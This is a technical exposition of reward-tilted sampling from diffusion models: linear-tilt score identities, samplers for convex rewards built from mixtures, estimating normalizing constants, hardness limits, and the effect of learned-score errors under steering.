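∇ log π_σ(x) = v/√(1−σ²) + s_σ( x + σ²v/√(1−σ²) ).

For a linear reward, the steered score is the base score evaluated at a shifted point, plus a constant vector. One query to the network therefore replaces the average over every output the noisy state might become, which the steering correction requires for a general reward.

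A standard Gaussian in one dimension makes a quick check. If p = N(0,1), the noised distribution is N(0,1) at every level, so s_σ(x) = −x. The identity then gives

v/a − x − σ²v/a = v(1−σ²)/a − x = av − x.

Tilting N(0,1) by exp(vx) produces N(v,1). Noising that produces N(av,1), whose score is also av − x.

The identity is even simpler when written in terms of the average clean output given a noisy one, which is what the network predicts. *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) shows that the tilted distribution's average at x is exactly the base distribution's average at x′. In the two-point example, rewards of 0 for −1 and 1 for +1 correspond to v = 1/2 when λ = 1, so the base average tanh(ax/σ²) becomes tanh(ax/σ² + 1/2). At x = 0, where the noisy value is equally consistent with both points, the tilted average is 0.46, the mean of a distribution that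 produces +1 with probability 73%.

McDonald also extends the identity to rewards with an extra term −(s/2)‖x‖², for any s ≥ 0 (with λ = 1). This term has the same shape as the noise term, so it acts like a lower noise level, and the sampler queries the network at

σ′ = σ/√(1 + sσ²)

and at a correspondingly adjusted point. A reward that curves downward equally in all d directions is therefore easy, although one that curves downward in a single direction can be NP-hard.

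### The sampler and its running time

The steered sampler is the ordinary diffusion sampler with each score computed from the identity. The 2022 guarantee for unsteered sampling then applies with the same R. Moitra and colleagues prove that, for any v, the output is within W₂ distance ε of the target after a time polynomial in d, R and 1/ε.

This bound does not depend on the length of v, whereas reweighting becomes impractical as v grows. Take 100 fair coin flips, written as −1 and +1, and let every entry of v equal 1. The target then produces +1 in each coordinate with probability 88%, and its KL divergence from p is about 33. Reweighting needs about exp(KL) draws, which here is more than 10¹⁴. Independent coins are easy to tilt without the theorem, but it gives the same guarantee when the coordinates depend on each other in complicated ways.

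### Estimating the normalizing constant

Sampling from a single linear tilt does not require its normalizing constant Z(v) = E_p[exp(v·X)], but algorithms that combine several linear tilts to handle other rewards need each tilt's constant to mix them in the right proportions.

The direct method estimates Z(v) by averaging exp(v·X) over draws from p. In the coin example, Z(v) is cosh(1)¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁸. Most of this value comes from outcomes with around 88 heads, which occur about once in 10¹⁵ draws. In a million draws, the highest number of heads is 73 or 74, and the estimate is typically thousands of times too small. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of coins.

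Moitra and colleagues instead raise the tilt from 0 to v in N equal steps and write the constant as a product of ratios:

Z(v) = Z(v/N)/Z(0) · Z(2v/N)/Z(v/N) · … · Z(v)/Z((N−1)v/N), with Z(0) = 1.

The n-th ratio equals the average of exp(v·X/N), where X is drawn from the distribution with tilt (n−1)v/N. The linear sampler can produce these draws. If N is at least R‖v‖, the exponent lies between −1 and 1, so every term in the average lies between 1/e and e and no rare draw can dominate it.

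For the coins, R and ‖v‖ are both 10, so N = 100. The ratios rise gradually from about 1.005 to about 2.1. Splitting the same million draws into 10,000 per step gives the product to within about 1%. In general, errors in the ratios can add up, so the proof requires a relative error of order ε/N in each. This takes roughly N³/ε² draws in total, up to logarithmic factors. Here the running time does depend on the length of v.

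### Querying the network outside its training range

All of this assumes exact scores. A real network's error is small on average over noised outputs of p, but the steered sampler evaluates the network at shifted inputs, where the error may be larger. The shift σ²v/√(1−σ²) is about 0.29v at σ = 0.5, 1.86v at σ = 0.9 and 6.9v at σ = 0.99, and it grows without bound as σ approaches 1.

In the Gaussian example, the query points at level σ of a steered run follow N(v/a, 1), while the training points followed N(0, 1). With v = 3 and σ = 0.9, the typical query is 6.9 standard deviations from the centre, and only about three training points in a trillion land that far out. If the network's score were off by 1,000 everywhere beyond that point, its average squared error would still be about 0.000003. In their conclusion, Moitra and colleagues say this mismatch is why handling errors is "non-trivial".

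No result from 2026 solves this problem. *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues, November 2026) is the nearest theory from the same group, but it concerns sampling without a reward. Under the standard bound, the effect of score errors can grow with the square root of the length of the noising process. Giapitzakis and colleagues remove most of that growth from the bound when p satisfies a Poincaré inequality, which roughly means that p has no well-separated clusters. If p has such clusters, the samples still give accurate estimates of quantities with the same average in every cluster, but the relative weights of the clusters may be wrong. They note that research on errors in inference-time alignment has so far looked at the reward model, not the generator.

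Errors in cluster weights matter far more once a tilt multiplies them. In the earlier example, one output in a billion had weight 10¹², and the target produced it 99.9% of the time. A linear tilt with v = 27.6 creates these weights if the rare output is 1 and all others are 0. Suppose the learned model gives the rare output a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹. No realistic number of samples would reveal the difference, but the learned model's target would produce the rare output only 50% of the time. So a small average error under p is not enough to guarantee accurate steering for every v. A guarantee would also need a limit on the strength of the tilt or an assumption about where the errors lie.

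Whether such a discrepancy counts as an error depends on the purpose. Wen, Grenioux and colleagues (2026) observe in *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models* that someone who generates images usually wants to steer the model's own distribution, whereas a chemist wants the true physical distribution. For the chemist, they give a correction that works with an imperfect model and test it on small molecules such as alanine dipeptide. The correction needs a known energy function for the true distribution and a model that supplies densities as well as scores, so it does not carry over to ordinary image models. They also stress that running more particles does not remove the model's own error.

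Even for the image user, a learned score field is usually not the exact score of any distribution, and steering can expose errors that were previously harmless. Suppose the target is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the network adds to the true score a swirl around the origin whose size is c times the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so unsteered samples still follow the correct distribution. A linear tilt moves the distribution's centre away from the origin and also shifts the points where the network is evaluated. At the new centre, the swirl becomes a sideways push of size c‖v‖/√(1−σ²).

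Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, analyze this mechanism for classifier-free guidance, a popular heuristic that exaggerates the difference between a model's scores with and without a prompt. For a class of Gaussian mixtures, they prove that such formerly invisible errors eventually cause most of the score-related damage as guidance gets stronger. They also cite a one-dimensional example from 2024 in which arbitrarily small average errors, with strong enough guidance, send samples outside the data's range with high probability. Both results concern a different steering rule, but they suggest that linear tilts are unlikely to be safe at every strength.

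Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, reach a similar view from experiments on combining several conditional models, for instance to predict the joint effect of two drugs from data on each alone. When the combined target lies where the training distributions have little probability, score error does more harm than the approximations made during sampling. A particle method meant to correct those approximations reinforces the score error. They conjecture that in some of these settings no efficient sampling-time method can succeed.

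Another option is to train the network on the points that steering will query. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, do this for data on the corners of a cube. Every output then has the same ‖x₀‖², so the quadratic part of the noise term drops out and many combinations of point and noise level have the same correct answer. A query far from the origin at high noise is equivalent to one at an ordinary distance at lower noise. Its direction may still be unusual, so they also randomly rescale the data's coordinates during training to cover such directions. They make a yes-or-no reward linear by adding it to each output as an extra coordinate.

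Their tests measure the effect of network error directly, since the correct answer is known:

- For 4×4 Sudoku, they drew 3,000 valid grids with the exact average and 3,000 with the network. The exact version reached all 288 valid grids about equally often. The network reached 287 but clearly favoured some of them.
- For 9×9 Sudoku with λ = 1/3 and no cells given, a perfect sampler would produce a valid grid 95% of the time. The network managed 87%.
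- For handwritten digits, one version of the sampler overshot at moderate strength, producing the requested digit 57.8% of the time when the exact tilt gives 45.9%.

These errors are modest, but the problems are small and the training was designed for this purpose, unlike that of an off-the-shelf image model.

*Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (Mandal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to avoid unusual queries, which is to reweight the training data with exp(v·x) and train a new model on the result. This brings back the problem of rare high-weight draws, and the constants in the paper's error bounds grow exponentially with the strength of the tilt.

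### What a linear reward can express

A linear reward on raw pixels is a weighted sum of their values. It can give a higher score to an image that is brighter, redder or darker in its left half. The score changes at a constant rate with brightness, so medium brightness cannot score higher than both extremes. Each pixel contributes independently of the others, so the reward cannot add a bonus when two pixels match, and it cannot detect objects such as dogs.

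With McDonald's extra term, the reward can also be −(s/2)‖x − x*‖², which favours outputs close to a reference x*. In pixel space, this mostly pulls samples toward a copy of the reference image.

McDonald and Bartlett's extra coordinate makes any yes-or-no reward linear, but the hardness proofs still apply. If the reward is "w·x = 0" on the corners of a cube, sampling from a strong linear tilt of the extended distribution solves PARTITION. The extended distribution's scores must therefore be intractable in the worst case unless NP ⊆ BPP, so the difficulty has moved from sampling to training.

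### Rewards linear in learned features

Many useful qualities are close to linear in the features a pretrained network computes, though far from linear in pixels. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) uses this to steer with rewards of the form v·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features. For images, φ is CLIP, a network that maps pictures and captions into a shared space. The LAION aesthetic score, a widely used predictor of how attractive people find an image, is exactly linear in normalized CLIP features.

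The linear-tilt identity requires a diffusion model of the features themselves. Karczewski and colleagues therefore train one model to denoise an image and its CLIP features together, with a separate noise level for each. Steering shifts only the feature input, and the generated image changes to match because the model has learned which images go with which features. After this one-time training, the user can choose any linear reward and any strength without extra computation per sample.

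Karczewski and colleagues also avoid the growing shift near full noise by adding McDonald's extra term. Normalized CLIP features all have length 1, so this term leaves the target unchanged, but it changes the points at which the network is queried. With s = 0.01, the query point at σ = 1 is about 10v, whereas with a purely linear tilt it would go to infinity. The two formulas are equivalent for exact scores but behave differently for a learned network, and they tune s by experiment.

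On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they steered toward a higher aesthetic score. With the score measured in standard deviations and λ about 0.29, one steered sample matched the best of 16 ordinary samples in score and realism, in a sixteenth of the computing time. Two other aesthetic predictors that do not use CLIP also rated the steered images higher. Up to this strength, the results agreed with the exact tilt of the learned model, which they estimated by reweighting unsteered samples. Stronger tilts raised the scores further but made the images less realistic.

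This is good evidence that the identity still holds for a learned network when steering is mild. But if 16 draws are enough to reach the same score, the target is not far from p. The theorem improves most on reweighting when reweighting would take billions of draws, and nobody can check the output against the exact tilt this way for those targets.

The same idea works less precisely for molecules. Karczewski and colleagues took a generator that writes molecules as text, one symbol at a time, and trained it to accept noisy molecular features as an extra input. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on these features amounts to tilting the base distribution. They fitted linear predictors for properties such as solubility in fat, and could raise or lower several properties at once. For a given change in a property, the generator stayed closer to the base model than versions trained on that property directly.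 But measured by KL divergence, it got only about halfway from the base distribution to the intended tilt.

The linear predictors add a further error because they explained only 75–80% of the variance (R²) in the three properties tested. If the true and predicted rewards are jointly Gaussian under p, the KL divergence between the target for the true reward and the target for the predicted reward is 1 − R² times the divergence between p and the true target. That ratio is 20–25% here, even with a perfect sampler.

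Some existing models need no retraining. Kandinsky 2.2, a text-to-image system, generates CLIP features by diffusion and then turns them into a picture with a separate decoder, so one can tilt the first stage and leave the decoder alone. Karczewski and colleagues used this to shift a lighthouse scene toward the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The pictures changed abruptly as the strength of the tilt varied, and simply interpolating between the two sets of features balanced style and prompt better.

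## Convex rewards that depend on few directions: algorithms built from linear tilts

A sampler for linear tilts can also handle many rewards that are not linear. Set λ = 1 again, and suppose a reward satisfies

exp(r(x)) = w₁ exp(v₁·x) + … + w_m exp(v_m·x)

for some vectors v_i and positive weights w_i. Multiplying both sides by p(x) shows that the target is a mixture of m linear tilts. Tilt i contributes a total mass of w_i Z(v_i), where Z(v_i) is its normalizing constant. The sampler therefore picks i with probability proportional to w_i Z(v_i) and then draws x from the tilt of p by v_i. The previous section's sampler and its stepwise estimate of Z supply both ingredients.

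With two terms of weight 1, the reward is within log 2 of the larger of v₁·x and v₂·x. If v₁·x is large for bright images and v₂·x is large for red ones, an image can score well by being either bright or red. The linear reward (v₁ + v₂)·x adds the two scores instead.

Moitra and colleagues used such mixtures for convex quadratic rewards in February 2026 and extended the method to general convex rewards in May. The reward can depend on x only through a few numbers, written as Bx, where B is a k × d matrix and k is small. Let D be an upper bound on the length of Bx over all outputs x of p.

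### Convex quadratics

Take r(x) = ½‖Bx‖², a convex quadratic of rank at most k. Its exponential is an average of exponentials of linear functions:

exp(‖Bx‖²/2) = E exp(z·Bx), with z drawn from N(0, I_k).

To check this, write the average as an integral against the Gaussian density (2π)^(−k/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2) and complete the square:

z·Bx − ‖z‖²/2 = ‖Bx‖²/2 − ‖z − Bx‖²/2.

The first term on the right does not involve z, and the exponential of the second integrates to (2π)^(k/2), which cancels the constant. The February paper prints d instead of k in this exponent, which makes no difference after normalization. Physicists call the identity the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform and use it to replace interactions among many particles with a shared random field.

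The target is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each point z in k-dimensional space, with tilt vector v = Bᵀz. The density of z is proportional to Z(Bᵀz)·exp(−‖z‖²/2).

For example, flip 100 fair coins, written as −1 and +1, and let the reward be 0.0075 S², where S is their sum. The reward grows quickly as more coins agree, so most of the target's probability lies near 93 heads or near 93 tails. Fair coins produce 93 or more heads about once in 10²⁰ tries, so reweighting ordinary samples would take far too many of them. Here k = 1 and Bx is about 0.122 S. The density of z is proportional to exp(−z²/2)·cosh(0.122z)¹⁰⁰, which has two peaks, at about ±10.5. Given z = 10.5, the coins are independent and each shows heads 93% of the time. *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* explains that, for models of this kind, the transform turns a sum over 2^d sign patterns into a one-dimensional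 integral.

For a general base distribution, the algorithm of Moitra and colleagues replaces the continuous range of z with a grid:

1. Lay a grid with spacing ε/(54D) over the ball of radius D + 2√k + 2√log(54/ε) in z-space.
2. At each grid point, estimate Z(Bᵀz) and multiply it by exp(−‖z‖²/2).
3. Draw a grid point z with probability proportional to the result.
4. Draw x from the linear tilt with v = Bᵀz.

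The output is within W₂ distance ε of the target. The running time is polynomial in d, R, ‖B‖, D^k, k^k and ε^(−k), so the algorithm is efficient when k is constant and the other quantities are moderate. Steering harder increases the running time, because dividing the reward by λ replaces D with D/√λ.

In the coin example with ε = 0.1, the prescribed grid has about 255,000 points, far more than necessary. Replacing the full integral with a grid multiplies the target's density at x by the sum of exp(−‖z − Bx‖²/2) over the grid points. In one dimension with spacing 1, this sum varies by only about one part in 10⁸ as Bx moves between grid points. About 40 points would therefore be enough for the coins, and the factor ε^(−k) comes more from the method of proof than from the problem. The factor D^k is harder to avoid because the grid still has to fill a k-dimensional ball. With ten directions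 and the same D, even spacing 1 needs about 10¹⁴ points.

### Why alternating draws get stuck

Gibbs sampling is a simple alternative to the grid that samples x and z together. It alternates between drawing x from a linear tilt determined by z and drawing z from a Gaussian with mean Bx, so it never has to estimate a normalizing constant. Under mild conditions, it eventually converges to the right distribution.

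Moitra and colleagues give an example in which this sampler takes far too long to converge. In it, p consists of two equally likely Gaussian clouds centred at u and −u, and the reward is proportional to (u·x)². If z is positive, the linear tilt favours the cloud at u. An x drawn from that cloud gives the next z a positive mean, so the next z is almost certainly positive too.

For example, if the clouds are very narrow, the reward is ½(u·x)² and u has length 2, then z has mean 4 and standard deviation 1 while x is near u. The sampler then switches clouds about once in 20,000 rounds. If u has length 3, it switches about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ rounds, so in practice the run never leaves the cloud where it started, whatever share of the target the other cloud holds. The grid algorithm avoids this problem because it computes the weights of positive and negative z before drawing anything.

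The 2022 paper on Ising models still uses a random walk, but adds a temperature variable to overcome the same obstacle. At high temperature the distribution is flat enough for the walk to cross between clusters, and the temperature then drops again after the crossing. When the number of strongly convex directions is fixed, the running time grows only as a power of log(1/ε). However, the method needs an explicit formula for the Ising model, and a diffusion model does not provide such a formula for p.

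### From quadratics to any convex reward

Most convex functions have no identity like Hubbard–Stratonovich. The May paper instead samples using a reward that is slightly too high and rejects some of the samples.

The reward is r(x) = f(Bx), where f is convex and L-Lipschitz on a k-dimensional ball of radius D. (L-Lipschitz means that f changes by at most L times the distance moved.) The algorithm must be able to query the value and the slope of f at any point. It starts by choosing points u₁, …, u_m so that every point of the ball lies within 1/(2L) of one of them. At each u_i it takes the tangent plane

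ℓ_i(u) = f(u_i) + g_i·(u − u_i),

where g_i is the slope of f at u_i. It then combines the planes into a log-sum-exp function,

G(u) = 1 + log( exp ℓ₁(u) + … + exp ℓ_m(u) ).

This G is an upper envelope of f: everywhere on the ball,

f(u) ≤ G(u) ≤ f(u) + 1 + log m.

The proof takes three steps:

1. A convex function lies on or above all its tangent planes, so the highest plane at u is at most f(u).
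2. Some u_i lies within 1/(2L) of u. On the way from u_i to u, f rises by at most ½ and ℓ_i falls by at most ½. They are equal at u_i, so ℓ_i(u) is at least f(u) − 1, and so is the highest plane.
3. A sum of m exponentials is at least the largest of them and at most m times the largest. Its logarithm therefore exceeds the highest plane by between 0 and log m, and adding 1 gives both inequalities.

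Each ℓ_i(Bx) is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the tilt of p by G(Bx) is a mixture of m linear tilts. The algorithm draws x from this mixture and accepts it with probability exp(f(Bx) − G(Bx)), which lies between 1/(e·m) and 1. Accepted samples follow the target distribution because their density is proportional to p(x)·exp(G(Bx))·exp(f(Bx) − G(Bx)) = p(x)·exp(f(Bx)).

A log-sum-exp function that matched f more closely would make rejection unnecessary. Calafiore, Gaubert and Possieri (2018), in *Log-sum-exp neural networks and posynomial models*, prove that functions T·log Σ exp(ℓ_i/T) can approximate any convex function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. But they let the temperature T shrink toward zero, and the exponential of such a function is a sum raised to the power T, which is an ordinary mixture only when T = 1.

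Moitra and colleagues call it "unclear" whether T = 1 is enough for every convex function. A short calculation shows that it is not enough for f(u) = |u|. Let F(u) = Σ w_i exp(z_i u) with positive weights. The sum Σ w_i (exp(z_i) + exp(−z_i) − 2e)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

F(2) + F(−2) + (2 + 4e²)·F(0) − 4e·(F(1) + F(−1)) ≥ 0.

For F(u) = exp(|u|), the left side equals 2 − 2e², or about −12.8. A positive mixture therefore cannot approximate exp(|u|) arbitrarily well, however many terms it has, so some correction, such as rejection, is unavoidable.

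### What the envelope costs

The ball needs at most m = (1 + 4LD)^k tangent planes, and the running time is polynomial in m, d, R, L, ‖B‖ and 1/ε. With L = 1 and D = 5, the bound is 441 planes for two directions (k = 2) and about 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten (k = 10). In the worst case, the sampler accepts one in e·m proposals, or one in 1,200 for two directions and one in 4.5 × 10¹³ for ten.

Rejection sampling from the base model is a baseline that works for any k and doesn't need f to be convex. It accepts a base sample x with probability exp(f(Bx) − f(0) − LD). Since f differs from f(0) by at most LD on the ball, this takes at most e^(2LD) tries per accepted sample on average. The next table compares this bound with the number of planes. Its second column could come from the same reward with λ = 0.1, which multiplies L by ten.

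| | LD = 5 | LD = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, k = 1 | 21 | 201 |
| Planes, k = 2 | 441 | 40,401 |
| Planes, k = 3 | 9,261 | 8.1 × 10⁶ |
| Planes, k = 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Base samples for plain rejection, any k | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

The envelope is most useful for strong steering in two or three directions. With ten directions, its bound is better than plain rejection's only when LD exceeds about 22, where both bounds are already near 10¹⁹ or above.

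The formal tolerances are also far from practical. Suppose k = 2, L = 1, D = 5, R = 5, ‖B‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The proof then requires linear-tilt samples within W₂ distance of about 10⁻⁹ and normalizing constants accurate to about two parts in 10²¹. Estimating a constant that precisely by averaging would take more than 10⁴⁰ random draws. Most of this strictness comes from slack in the proof. The rejection step does not amplify relative errors in the constants much, so if the linear-tilt samples were exact, constants accurate to about one part in 10,000 would be enough.

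Some rewards require much less computation than the bound suggests. If f is the largest of m linear functions, those functions can serve as the planes. The net and the extra 1 in G are unnecessary, and the sampler accepts at least one proposal in m on average. For |u|, two planes are enough. The number of directions no longer matters, so the largest of 20 linear functions is manageable even if they involve 20 directions. The factor (1 + 4LD)^k comes from covering a curved function about which nothing else is known.

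Curved rewards can force a mixture to have exponentially many parts. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (2024) turns the Hubbard–Stratonovich mixture for Ising-type models into a finite one and remarks that the number of parts must grow exponentially with the rank. Its example has k separate groups of coins, with a strong reward for agreement within each group. Each group can settle on heads or tails, so there are 2^k clusters. This limits decompositions into simple parts but not sampling in general, since one could sample each group separately.

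### Why mixtures cannot produce concave rewards

Positive mixtures of linear tilts correspond to convex rewards. For a single direction, let g(u) = log Σ w_i exp(z_i u). Then g″(u) is the variance of z_i when one picks i with probability proportional to w_i exp(z_i u), so it is never negative and g is convex. The same argument covers continuous mixtures, and Calafiore and colleagues use it in several dimensions with a covariance matrix in place of the variance.

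Rejection sampling does not solve this problem efficiently. Suppose f is 0 at the centre of an interval and falls to −M at both ends. A convex upper envelope G must be at least 0 at the centre, and therefore also at one of the ends. Near that end, the sampler accepts at most about one proposal in e^M. If the mixture puts most of its probability there, the sampler almost never accepts a proposal.

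The Hubbard–Stratonovich identity has a version for concave quadratics, but its field is imaginary. In one dimension, exp(−y²/2) is the average of cos(zy) over Gaussian z. The cosine is sometimes negative, and a sampler cannot choose a component with negative probability. Estimating the average by simulation also fails when y is large, a difficulty physicists call the sign problem. At y = 5, the true value is 0.0000037 while individual terms have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so distinguishing the average from zero takes tens of billions of draws.

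Wang, Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Nuclear Quantum Effects as a Denoising Problem*, found a way to keep the field real. They simulate atomic nuclei under quantum mechanics, where the target contains a factor exp(−½xᵀKx) with a known matrix K. They split the exponent as

−½xᵀKx = −‖x‖²/(2σ²) + ½xᵀ(I/σ² − K)x.

The first part has the same shape as the noise that a diffusion model removes, so a denoiser can handle it. If σ² is less than one over the largest eigenvalue of K, the second part is convex and the ordinary transform applies. Their sampler alternates between drawing the auxiliary variable and denoising. For several hydrogen isotopes, using one denoiser per system, it matched reference simulations of a proton shared by two water molecules and of liquid water with 216 molecules.

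This is consistent with the hardness results, because alternating draws can get stuck here too. Each round moves x by a distance of order σ, so large collective rearrangements happen slowly, as Wang and colleagues note. For the PARTITION instance (3, 1, 1, 1), σ must stay below 0.07, but a coordinate must move by more than 1 to change sign. A run that reaches one of the two solutions will practically never find the other.

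In some cases the same split works with the grid algorithm, which doesn't get stuck. The extended linear rule from the previous section, which Karczewski and colleagues also use for image features, gives exact scores for p tilted by −(s/2)‖x‖². The grid algorithm can then use this tilted distribution as its base and add a convex quadratic in k directions. The combined reward can be concave. For example, it can penalize the squared distance from x to a k-dimensional subspace. In posterior sampling, this corresponds to measuring all but k directions, with the same noise in each measurement. The running time grows exponentially with k, the number of unmeasured directions. PARTITION is at the opposite extreme, with one measured direction and d − 1 unmeasured ones.

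### Is convexity necessary?

Moitra and colleagues claim that convexity and low dimension are "provably necessary". This must be a claim about whole classes of rewards, meaning that dropping either condition leaves a class that contains some hard rewards. An individual reward can lack one of the two properties and still be tractable, as the subspace penalty and the maximum of 20 linear functions show.

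The MAX-CUT reduction supports the claim for low dimension, because it also applies to algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the entries, and the envelope algorithm is one of these when k is fixed.

For convexity, the claim rests on PARTITION instances with very large entries. The running time in the envelope theorem can grow with L and ‖B‖, so with entries that large its guarantee would be exponential in d even for a convex reward. PARTITION therefore rules out a kind of algorithm that the envelope method does not provide even for convex rewards. The May paper repeats the hardness conclusion but omits the caveat about large entries that Moitra and colleagues gave in February.

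The case of a non-convex reward that depends on few directions, with moderate LD, remains undecided. Plain rejection sampling handles the part where LD is at most a constant times log d, because e^(2LD) is then polynomial in d. The open range therefore starts where LD grows faster than log d and ends where it becomes exponential in d.

*Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* suggests how to get further into this range. On the cube, the running time of its algorithm depends mainly on the number of strongly convex directions, but it grows exponentially with the strength of the curvature in concave directions. To keep that exponent small, the algorithm first applies a linear tilt that moves the samples near the right place, then uses rejection sampling.

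Suppose that under p, w·x is roughly Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is −½(w·x)². Rejection sampling from p succeeds about once in 10¹¹ tries. The reward equals −½(w·x − 5)² − 5w·x plus a constant. Tilting p by the linear part shifts the mean of w·x to 5, and rejection sampling with the remaining part then succeeds about 71% of the time.

This recentring would also work for diffusion models, with the linear-tilt sampler supplying the proposals. When the reward depends on a single direction w, some centre c always equals the mean of w·x after the matching tilt. With that centre, the acceptance rate is at least exp(−½ × variance), where the variance is that of w·x under the tilted distribution. The cases that may be hard are base distributions that stay widely spread along w after the best tilt. No published algorithm handles all of these in time polynomial in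 LD, and no hardness proof rules one out.

### Do learned rewards have this shape?

Neither paper by Moitra and colleagues tests a learned reward model, and the assumptions look implausible in pixel space. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so if a reward were convex in pixel values between 0 and 1, some image made entirely of 0s and 1s would score at least as high as any photograph. Learned rewards also combine thousands of pixels through many nonlinear layers, so there is no reason to expect them to depend on only a few pixel directions.

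The assumptions are more realistic in the space of learned features. The linear predictors of Karczewski and colleagues have k = 1, and so does any weighted sum of them, because the weights merge into one vector. More directions are needed only when predictors combine nonlinearly. The maximum of several linear scores, which is high when at least one score is high, is convex. The minimum is high only when all the scores are high, and it is concave, so the envelope method does not cover it. Someone designing a drug that must both bind to its target and dissolve in water may well want the minimum.

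Classifier log probabilities also tend to be concave rewards. A standard classifier computes a linear score for each class from its last layer of features, and the log probability of a class is its score minus the log-sum-exp of all the scores, so it is concave in those features. The negative log probability, which steers away from the class, is a log-sum-exp reward with one term per class. Plain rejection sampling is still efficient for steering toward a class at λ = 1 if the class is common, because the acceptance rate is the average probability that the classifier gives to the class.

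Convex quadratics occur in practice as bonuses for unusual outputs. Moitra and colleagues cite bonuses of the form xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is a positive-definite matrix, in rare-event simulation and reinforcement learning. Σ⁻¹ has full rank, so the theorem applies only if one keeps just the few most important directions. Rewards for resembling any of a few stored patterns, as in the Hopfield networks that *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* treats, already have low rank.

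The joint model of Karczewski and colleagues could supply the linear tilts for an envelope in feature space, but their experiments cover only linear rewards and closeness to a reference. Building the envelope would also require a normalizing constant for every plane and network evaluations under many tilts, some with slopes as steep as L. Errors in the learned scores could distort the mixture weights as well as the samples.

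A reward doesn't have to fit the assumptions exactly. If a convex function of a few features stays within δ of the true reward, a second rejection step corrects the difference and increases the expected computation by at most a factor of e^(2δ/λ). For δ = 0.5, this factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

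## Guarantees that need a friendlier model or a weaker goal

Restoring a photograph usually involves a concave quadratic reward that curves in thousands of directions. The linear-tilt algorithms rarely apply to such rewards, and in the worst case no efficient sampler exists for them. A proof that a method works efficiently must therefore assume something about the base distribution or the measuring device, or settle for a weaker goal than sampling from the target.

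Several of these proofs use Langevin dynamics, a sampling method much older than diffusion models. It repeats the step

x ← x + h·∇ log π(x) + √(2h)·Z,

where h is a small step size and Z is fresh Gaussian noise. It needs the target's score only at noise level zero, which is the base score plus the gradient of r/λ, so the intractable value function never enters. But Langevin dynamics crosses between separated clusters extremely slowly. It is provably fast if π is strongly log-concave, which means that log π curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction at every point. A Gaussian has this property, and a distribution with two separate clusters does not. As before, set λ = 1 for now.

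### Tilted transport

Bruna and Han convert a posterior sampling problem into an equivalent one that is more likely to be log-concave. The reward is −½xᵀQx + b·x, with Q = MᵀM/σ_y² and b = Mᵀy/σ_y². If Q is invertible, the reward equals −½(x − m)ᵀQ(x − m) plus a constant, where m = Q⁻¹b. The task is therefore equivalent to recovering x from a measurement m = x + noise, where the noise has covariance Q⁻¹.

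Let q_max and q_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q. The noise has variance at least 1/q_max in every direction, so it can be split into two independent parts. The first has variance 1/q_max in all directions, and the second has the remaining covariance Q⁻¹ − I/q_max. Write u for x plus the first part, so that m is u plus the second part. Then x can be drawn in two steps:

1. Draw u given m.
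2. Draw x given u.

The second step is ordinary denoising. The diffusion sampler starts at u, at the noise level that corresponds to variance 1/q_max, and runs down to zero. The first step is a new posterior sampling problem. Its base is p with noise of variance 1/q_max added, and each eigenvalue q of the old quadratic penalty becomes

q·q_max/(q_max − q),

which is larger than q unless q = 0. The new problem thus has a blurrier base and a more precise measurement, and both changes favour a single peak. In a direction with q = q_max the new eigenvalue is infinite, so the reading fixes u exactly. If the device measures every direction equally well, then u = m and only the denoising remains.

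Whether the new problem is log-concave depends on a property of the base called its susceptibility. Suppose someone observes an output of p through Gaussian noise of variance 1/t in each coordinate. The susceptibility χ_t(p) is the largest variance the output can still have in any direction after such a reading, in the worst case over all readings. The log density of the blurred base curves upward by at most q_max(q_max·χ − 1), where χ is the susceptibility at t = q_max. The new penalty curves downward by at least q_min·q_max/(q_max − q_min). The downward curvature wins everywhere if

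χ < 1/(q_max − q_min).

On the cube {−1, +1}^d, the coordinates remain independent after such a reading and each has variance at most 1, so χ = 1 for every t. The condition becomes q_max − q_min < 1, which is the Ising threshold from the hardness results. Bruna and Han prove this for an idealized process in continuous time and do not bound the number of discrete steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since specialized samplers succeed up to a gap of 4 for the random matrices of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

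Both very weak and very strong measurements can satisfy the condition. For example, let p consist of Gaussian clusters with variance 1 whose centres lie within distance 5 of the origin, and let q_max = 4q_min, so that the noise is twice as large in the worst-measured direction as in the best. Bruna and Han's bound on χ for such mixtures then guarantees log-concavity if the noise in the best-measured direction has a standard deviation above 4.2 or below 0.12. Large noise blurs the clusters together, while a precise measurement confines the output to a region too small for two peaks. Between these values, a measurement may be consistent with several clusters. Plain Langevin dynamics also works for very precise measurements (below about 0.10 in this example), so tilted transport helps most when the measurement is weak.

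The condition is much harder to satisfy if the device leaves some direction unmeasured. Then q_min = 0, and adding noise of variance 1/q_max must make the base itself log-concave. For a photograph with a missing patch and an accurate camera, that noise is tiny, so a base with separate clusters will fail the condition. Bruna and Han leave this case open.

For a real model, one can look for violations but not rule them out. The variance remaining after a reading u can be computed at any given u, because it equals the noise variance times the derivative of the network's average clean output with respect to u. But the susceptibility is a maximum over all readings, and Bruna and Han's general upper bound on it grows exponentially with the square of the radius outside which p is log-concave. They also show that the learned scores must be accurate along the steered path, not just on typical outputs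 of p, and consider this unavoidable in posterior sampling.

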